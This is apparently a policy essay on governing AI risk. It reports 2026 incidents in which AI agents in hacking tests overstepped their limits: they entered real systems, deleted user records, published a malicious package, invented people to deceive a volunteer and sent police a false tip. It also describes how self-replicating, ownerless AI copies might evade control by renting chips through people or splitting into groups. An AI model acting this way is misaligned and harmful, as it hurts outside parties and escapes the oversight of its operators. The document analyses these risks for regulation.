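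Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude had entered outside systems during hacking exercises. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but Anthropic concluded that it had disregarded considerable evidence that it was not.

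In a similar incident at the UK institute, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Seventeen came from Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

The programmer Simon Willison found this behaviour "entirely unsurprising", because the institute had given the agents internet access and disabled filters that normally block hacking. These conditions did make the attacks easier, but nobody had told the agents to deceive people, and a criminal would disable the filters too.

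In all these cases the agents seem to have been trying to finish their assigned tasks. Anthropic says that in the three incidents it disclosed in July, Claude did not copy itself out or deliberately try to escape. The incidents are therefore evidence of recklessness rather than a desire to spread. But a reckless agent might still copy itself if more machines would help it finish its task.

Newer models are not consistently better. When Anthropic recreated one of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later Claude models. But AISI found that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

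A person could also tell a model to spread. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told AFP that criminals using AI are currently a bigger threat than AI systems acting alone. If a criminal released a self-replicating model and then disappeared, victims would have as little chance of compensation as if the model had escaped on its own.

### Who paid for the incidents of 2026

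Hugging Face had to detect the attack, stop it and investigate the damage. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know whose agent was responsible, so it had nobody to bill or sue. OpenAI came forward five days later, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports.

OpenAI also had costs. Its investigation used 3 million hours of chip time, which experts valued at between $4 million and $15 million (Forlini, 2026, *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*). OpenAI may have taken that time from its research budget, which would have delayed its research. Either way, the investigation did not compensate Hugging Face.

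Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to build cyber defences, and for a public record of what the agents had done. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* notes that neither request was a lawsuit. OpenAI's statement mentions access to its models for defence and help with the investigation, but no payment.

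Other people suffered smaller harms. In the UK incident, a volunteer had to examine and reject the malicious code. In Philadelphia, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and their system marked the tip as spam. In two further cases, Claude obtained public data without paying the fee that government bodies normally charge for it, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

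The law on such harms is unsettled. For example, a Pennsylvania law forbids "a person" from knowingly giving the police false information, and it is unclear whether an AI agent counts as one. In October the US government said that AI companies must notify anyone affected by an incident. An official at the Federal Trade Commission added that they must "remedy any and all harm", according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). If officials enforced that requirement literally, it would resemble strict liability.

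These were relatively easy cases for liability, because each agent belonged to a test run by a known organisation that could stop it. AISI shut down all its test runs within an hour of the alarm. Even so, Anthropic took more than six months to find one incident from January 2026, and more than two months to find the false police tip. If nobody owned the copy, there would be no test records to search and nobody to come forward.

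### Liability for lost or published weights

If a copy has no owner who can be held responsible, a government could make the developer pay for letting the weights out. Suppose there is a 10% chance that thieves will steal a model, and that the theft would cost its developer $300 million in lost business and do $2 billion of harm to others. A $50 million security programme would halve that chance. The developer would not buy it, because it would reduce the developer's expected losses by only $15 million. If the developer also had to pay for the harm to others, the programme would reduce its expected losses by $115 million and be worth buying.

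Liability works fairly well for stolen weights, because investigators who recovered a copy could compare it with known models. If only one company had held those weights, the investigators would know who had lost them, though a thief could make this harder by altering the model. As with other catastrophes, a developer that could not pay for the damage from a large outbreak has too little reason to prevent one. Punitive damages would help only if a smaller outbreak came first.

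Deciding who should pay is harder when the weights are public. Suppose a criminal told Claude to spread an open-weight model, as the researchers did in May. The criminal would be the most obvious person to sue, followed by Anthropic, whose model did the hacking, and the company that published the weights. The publisher might be the easiest to find, but it would have had no control over the attack. It may also earn little from a model that benefits many other people. If it had to pay for all the harm but received none of those benefits, it might stop publishing models that do more good than harm.

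A charge on publication has the same weakness as a tax on each release of a self-spreading program. Once several open-weight models that can spread by themselves are public, one more adds little danger, so the charge on it would be close to zero.

### Limits on publishing weights

A limit on publication avoids this problem if it applies before the first such model appears. It is already too late for models that can take over easy, undefended machines, because anyone can download the small model from the May experiments. A limit could still keep models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra from becoming public, but governments have little time to introduce one if AISI is right about 2027.

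The companies' own policies now provide less protection against self-replication. Anthropic and OpenAI used to treat it as an ability that called for extra safeguards. By May 2026, Anthropic had removed it from its list of triggers for stricter security, and OpenAI had moved it to a category that does not delay a release. A licensing authority could itself require a test for self-replication.

Such a limit would also weaken some defences. Hugging Face used open-weight models to reconstruct the attack on its systems. Organisations that cannot access the best closed models, or do not want to send them confidential records, may depend on open ones. A regulator would have to judge whether a new model would help attackers more than defenders, and the answer could change once defenders had fixed the flaws the model could find.

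### Security standards

Security standards can protect both the weights and the machines that copies might take over. For weights, a standard has an advantage over liability because it applies even to a developer that could never pay for the damage from an outbreak. The standard should cover testing as well as storage, since OpenAI's models reached the internet from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. AISI has responded to its own incident by restricting internet access and introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

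A company that leaves a server unprotected suffers only part of the harm if a copy takes it over, and the copy's next victims suffer the rest. This is a classic externality, so the company spends too little on security. The UK's cyber agency advises organisations to fix serious flaws within hours instead of days and to disconnect old systems that they cannot maintain. It admits that none of this is new, which suggests that advice alone is not enough.

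Household devices need a different approach, because few owners know how to secure them. Anthropic based its estimates on Kimwolf, a criminal network that had taken over more than two million devices, mostly cheap TV boxes. Making a few manufacturers and importers sell secure devices would be easier than persuading two million owners to fix insecure ones. But the devices already in homes would remain vulnerable for years.

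### Closing rented compute to ownerless copies

A copy with money can rent a machine instead of stealing one. Governments could require cloud companies to check each customer's identity, as banks do. If a copy then used a person to rent machines for it, the authorities would have someone to question, tax or prosecute. But people disagree about whether such checks could keep ownerless copies off rented machines.

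Sceptics point out that suitable chips are scattered across the world and that people have rented powerful machines without any identity check. A single careless cloud company could undermine the precautions taken by all the others. A capable AI system could pay people to rent or buy chips for it, or set up companies that looked like ordinary start-ups. If it operated as dozens of separate groups, the police could close one without finding the others.

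Supporters reply that it is hard to stop an AI system from making money through crime, but easier to stop it from spending that money on large amounts of compute. The more copies work together, the more traces they leave. Legitimate companies would also have far more chips than an ownerless system, whose share would shrink as governments tracked new chips more carefully.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Some sceptics accept that governments could keep ownerless copies away from most of the world's chips, but doubt they could eliminate every one. Supporters mainly argue that the remaining copies would be too few to compete with legitimate users.

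Larger models also cost more to run. The small model from the May experiments runs on one chip that rents for $1–2 an hour, or $24–48 a day. A leading model with 10 terabytes of weights might need about 160 H100 chips, which would cost roughly $10,000–15,000 a day at the rental prices the researchers give. Renting that many chips is much easier to notice, and self-funding agents have so far struggled to earn even $10 a day.

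A rule that required identity checks only for large orders of cloud computing would catch many attempts to run the most capable models, while sparing students and small companies the paperwork. Cloud companies would need to share information about orders, because a copy could otherwise split a large order among them. The rule would do little about small models and nothing about copies running on hijacked computers. Better security would do more against those copies, since they would depend on finding poorly protected hardware.

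### Paying for removal

Someone also has to pay to remove copies whose owner nobody can find. The American oil-spill fund can pay for a clean-up when nobody knows which ship was responsible, and a small charge on AI developers could finance a similar fund. Careful developers would pay for outbreaks that others caused, so the charge would do little to make any developer safer. But the money would be available before an outbreak.

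The people removing the copies would also need legal authority to act on machines whose owners had done nothing wrong. A US court granted similar authority in a 2021 cybercrime case, when it allowed the FBI to delete malicious code from hundreds of privately owned email servers without asking the owners first.

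## Escape across borders

The owner of an AI system can also avoid a government's rules by operating from another country. Economists call it leakage when a regulated activity moves to places or people the rule does not cover.

In the earlier example, a tax of 30 cuts deployments from 80 to 50. If 12 of the 30 lost deployments move abroad, leakage is 40% and the world total falls by only 18. Total harm does not fall at all if looser rules abroad raise the harm from each relocated deployment from 30 to 75, because those 12 then do 900 in harm, as much as all 30 would have done at home.

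Leakage matters less for local harms than for harms that cross borders. A town whose data centre moves abroad gets its water and grid capacity back, but its residents can still be hit by a cyberattack from an AI system running anywhere in the world.

### How each instrument leaks

Companies can escape a tax on data centres by moving them abroad, so the cost of moving limits how high the tax can go. If running a deployment abroad costs its provider an extra 10, the provider will pay a tax of up to 10 but move to avoid a tax of 30. Faivre and Cen point out that relocation undermines taxes on consumption less, because customers are harder to move than computers.

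A company can escape a cap on training by training its models abroad. OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025) describes Chinese engineers who carried hard drives full of training data to Malaysia, where they rented servers with Nvidia chips that their companies could not buy at home. The finished model is a file, so the company can easily bring it home.

People can get around a licensing rule by downloading an unapproved model from a foreign website. Liability is less effective when the developer has little or nothing that a local court can seize. Suppose a foreign developer keeps $2 million in a country where its model does $500 million of harm. Unless courts in its home country enforce a judgment against it, the victims can collect only $2 million, however rich the developer is.

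### How easily data centres move

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Five American companies owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The US government can therefore regulate most of the world's compute, including some that American companies own abroad. A cap imposed by any other government would cover far less.

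New data centres can still change this within a few years. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel estimated in January 2025 that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Patel thought much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies, which suggests that strict rules on chips can move data centres.

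The evidence on taxes is weaker and mostly concerns moves between US states. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2019 that 90% of the data-centre investment that benefited from the state's sales-tax exemption would have gone elsewhere without it. The economist Timothy Bartik concluded in 2018 that incentives change between 2% and 25% of location decisions by businesses in general. Data centres probably respond more than most businesses because they employ few people and can serve distant customers. But moving to another country is harder than moving to the next state.

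Whether a tax drives data centres away also depends on its size. An H100 chip costs about $31,000 and, with cooling, uses about 12,000 kilowatt-hours a year, so Virginia's new electricity tax adds about $135 a year to the cost of running it. A 6% sales tax would add almost $1,900 to the chip's price. Virginia kept data centres' exemption from the sales tax, which gives them a much stronger reason to stay than the new tax gives them to leave.

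### How closely open-weight models follow

Refusing to license a dangerous model protects people only until a similar model is free to download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match the scores of earlier closed ones. On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

Other estimates are somewhat longer. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK AI Security Institute puts the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the nonprofit that makes Firefox, estimated a gap of 4.4 months based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

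Many people can download the best open models but lack the hardware to run them. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's recommended setup needs at least 64 chips. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. But models that are not the best can still do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which the open-weight GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update.

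The gap might change if the leading developers slowed down. Some developers train their models on the outputs of better ones, so a slowdown among the leaders could slow them too.

### Chip exports: from caps to a price

In less than two years, the US government has tried caps, a price and licences on exports of AI chips. It had restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since 2022. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration added limits for most other countries, partly to stop them from passing chips on to China.

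Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes the rule's system of tiers. Eighteen countries in the top tier faced few restrictions, while many others had a national allocation, which for most was about 50,000 H100s through 2027. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody knows how well the country caps would have worked.

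In August 2025 the administration then reportedly agreed to let Nvidia and its rival AMD sell weaker chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Exports To China Finally Approved*. There was little revenue to share, because Nvidia reported only about $50 million in sales of its H20, a chip designed for China, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025).

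In December 2025, President Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 to China in return for a 25% share for the government. The rules that followed in January combined a licence, a cap and a tax. Each export needed a licence, and shipments to China could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The government collected its share as a 25% duty on foreign-made chips passing through the United States, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. It probably used this indirect method because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

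The charge was not a Pigouvian tax, because nothing suggests that the government based it on the harm an extra chip would cause. It was probably also too low to reduce demand much. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that smuggled chips can sell for roughly 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so some Chinese buyers were already paying far more than an extra 25%.

### Effects on sales and smuggling

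Nvidia's sales to China, including Hong Kong, grew from $7.1 billion in 2021 to $17.1 billion in 2024, even as China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 26% to 13%. The early export controls limited which chips Nvidia could sell but did not stop the trade.

Licensed sales of the H200 and related chips reached $2.4 billion in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. If the 25% duty applied to the full price, it would have raised about $600 million. But according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, and did not explain why. China had also restricted imports to encourage companies to buy domestic chips, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter.

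Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its central estimate for 2025 alone is about three times that for 2024. It attributes part of the increase to tighter controls, which gave buyers more reason to smuggle.

These figures depend heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI started with public allegations, many of them unproven, and assumed that investigators had detected between 10% and 80% of the trade. It combined the result with an estimate based on the number of dealers in China and how much each sold. Trade records provide some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

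By the central estimate, smuggled chips provided about a third of China's compute, adding about half to what it got from other sources. They provided only about 3% of the world's compute. Smuggling seriously weakened the controls, but they probably still left China with much less compute than it would have bought in an open market.

Chinese companies could rent chips instead of smuggling them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how chip imports rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand as demand fell in China. On 16 November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports, issued a rule to close this gap. Chip sellers need a licence to supply a foreign data centre if they know it provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s. They must also check who the data centre serves. National Law Review's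 *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule requires licences for certain chips going to five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil.

It is too early to measure the effect, but the rule has gaps. It does not cover chips that Chinese companies rent inside the United States. A company could also rent 750 H100s from each of several unconnected data centres. By the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's figures, 750 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations, the strictest of the proposed training limits, in about 16 days. The rule may also face a legal challenge, because BIS had previously advised that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

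### Charging at the border

The European Union's carbon border levy is the main model for preventing a tax from driving production abroad. Since January 2026, importers of goods such as steel, cement and aluminium have owed a charge for the carbon dioxide emitted in making them. The charge follows the price of the EU's own carbon permits, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. Importers won't start buying the certificates that cover the charge until 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how well the levy works.

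Suppose a country's tax on electricity used for AI adds $1 to a domestic provider's $10 bill. Under a similar border charge, a foreign provider that had already paid 40 cents in electricity tax at home would owe another 60 cents. Moving abroad would no longer save money on sales to that country. Foreign governments would also have a reason to introduce their own tax, because they could then keep the revenue.

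A border charge on the electricity AI uses would be hard to calculate. Customs officers can weigh steel, but they can't tell from an AI model's answer where the model ran or how much electricity it used. The token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose avoids this problem because it does not depend on where the model runs, but it gives providers no reason to use less electricity. Neither charge applies to models that people download for free.

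### Market access and chip suppliers

A government can make foreign developers follow its rules before they sell to its residents. The EU's powers over general-purpose models work this way, and most foreign developers must appoint a representative in the EU. A government could also require insurance or a deposit, which would give victims a source of compensation.

Requiring developers to follow a country's rules in order to sell there works best in large markets. If the rules cost $50 million a year to follow, a developer that earns $500 million in a country will probably comply, but one that earns $20 million will leave. Small countries could gain influence by adopting common rules. But a developer that publishes its weights and sells nothing in a country has little to lose by ignoring that country's rules.

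Agreements among the countries that supply chips would reach further, because even a free model needs hardware. So few companies make advanced chips, and the machines and memory those chips require, that Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and the United States could together control most of the supply. As a partial precedent, the United States extended its controls on chip-making equipment in 2023, apparently to match Japanese and Dutch restrictions, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

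China's own chips are a gap in such an agreement, but a small one for now. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The larger problem is that export limits do not cap the world's compute, because chips that cannot go to China can go to American data centres instead. To cap it, the supplier countries would also have to limit themselves.

### What governments can adopt

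An instrument that prevents leakage is of little use if no government will adopt it. In the United States, the obstacles to adoption differ considerably between instruments.

| Instrument | Quickest route | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | A budget bill, with a simple majority in the Senate | A presidential veto |
| Cap on chip exports | A government rule, with no vote in Congress | A later administration can withdraw it |
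| Cap on training | An ordinary law, usually with 60 of 100 senators, or a treaty with two-thirds | Rival countries may not join |
| Compulsory licence | A state law, or a federal law with 60 senators | Congress could override state laws |
| Stricter liability | A state law or court ruling | Foreign developers may not pay |

Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass measures by simple majority, but only if they mainly affect taxes or spending. A reconciliation bill could include a token tax but not a ban on large training runs. In 2025, Republicans tried to use a budget bill to tie federal broadband money to a restriction on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the restriction.

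Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, so from January 2027 they could pass an AI tax without Republican votes. The main obstacle is still that President Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Faivre and Cen also warn that AI companies have the money and expertise to win exemptions, while the people a tax would help are too scattered to lobby as effectively.

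States can set licensing and liability rules without waiting for Congress. A company cannot easily escape these rules by moving to another state, because a state can regulate sales to its residents, and people can often sue where the harm occurred.

Export caps are the easiest to introduce but are easy to reverse, as the January 2025 rule showed. Congress could make them more durable by writing them into law. The elections may also have made it harder for Trump to relax them. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, the economist Guo Shan says the president now has less room to keep promises to China. Trump has nevertheless suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years.

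Competition with China is also an obstacle to any policy that would slow American developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects will overtake them. A lead of three to seven months would allow only a short pause. Qian replies in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough, so "get ahead first" could become a permanent excuse for not regulating. This is a good reason not to wait for a bigger lead, but it does not show that the United States could safely pause for long on its own.
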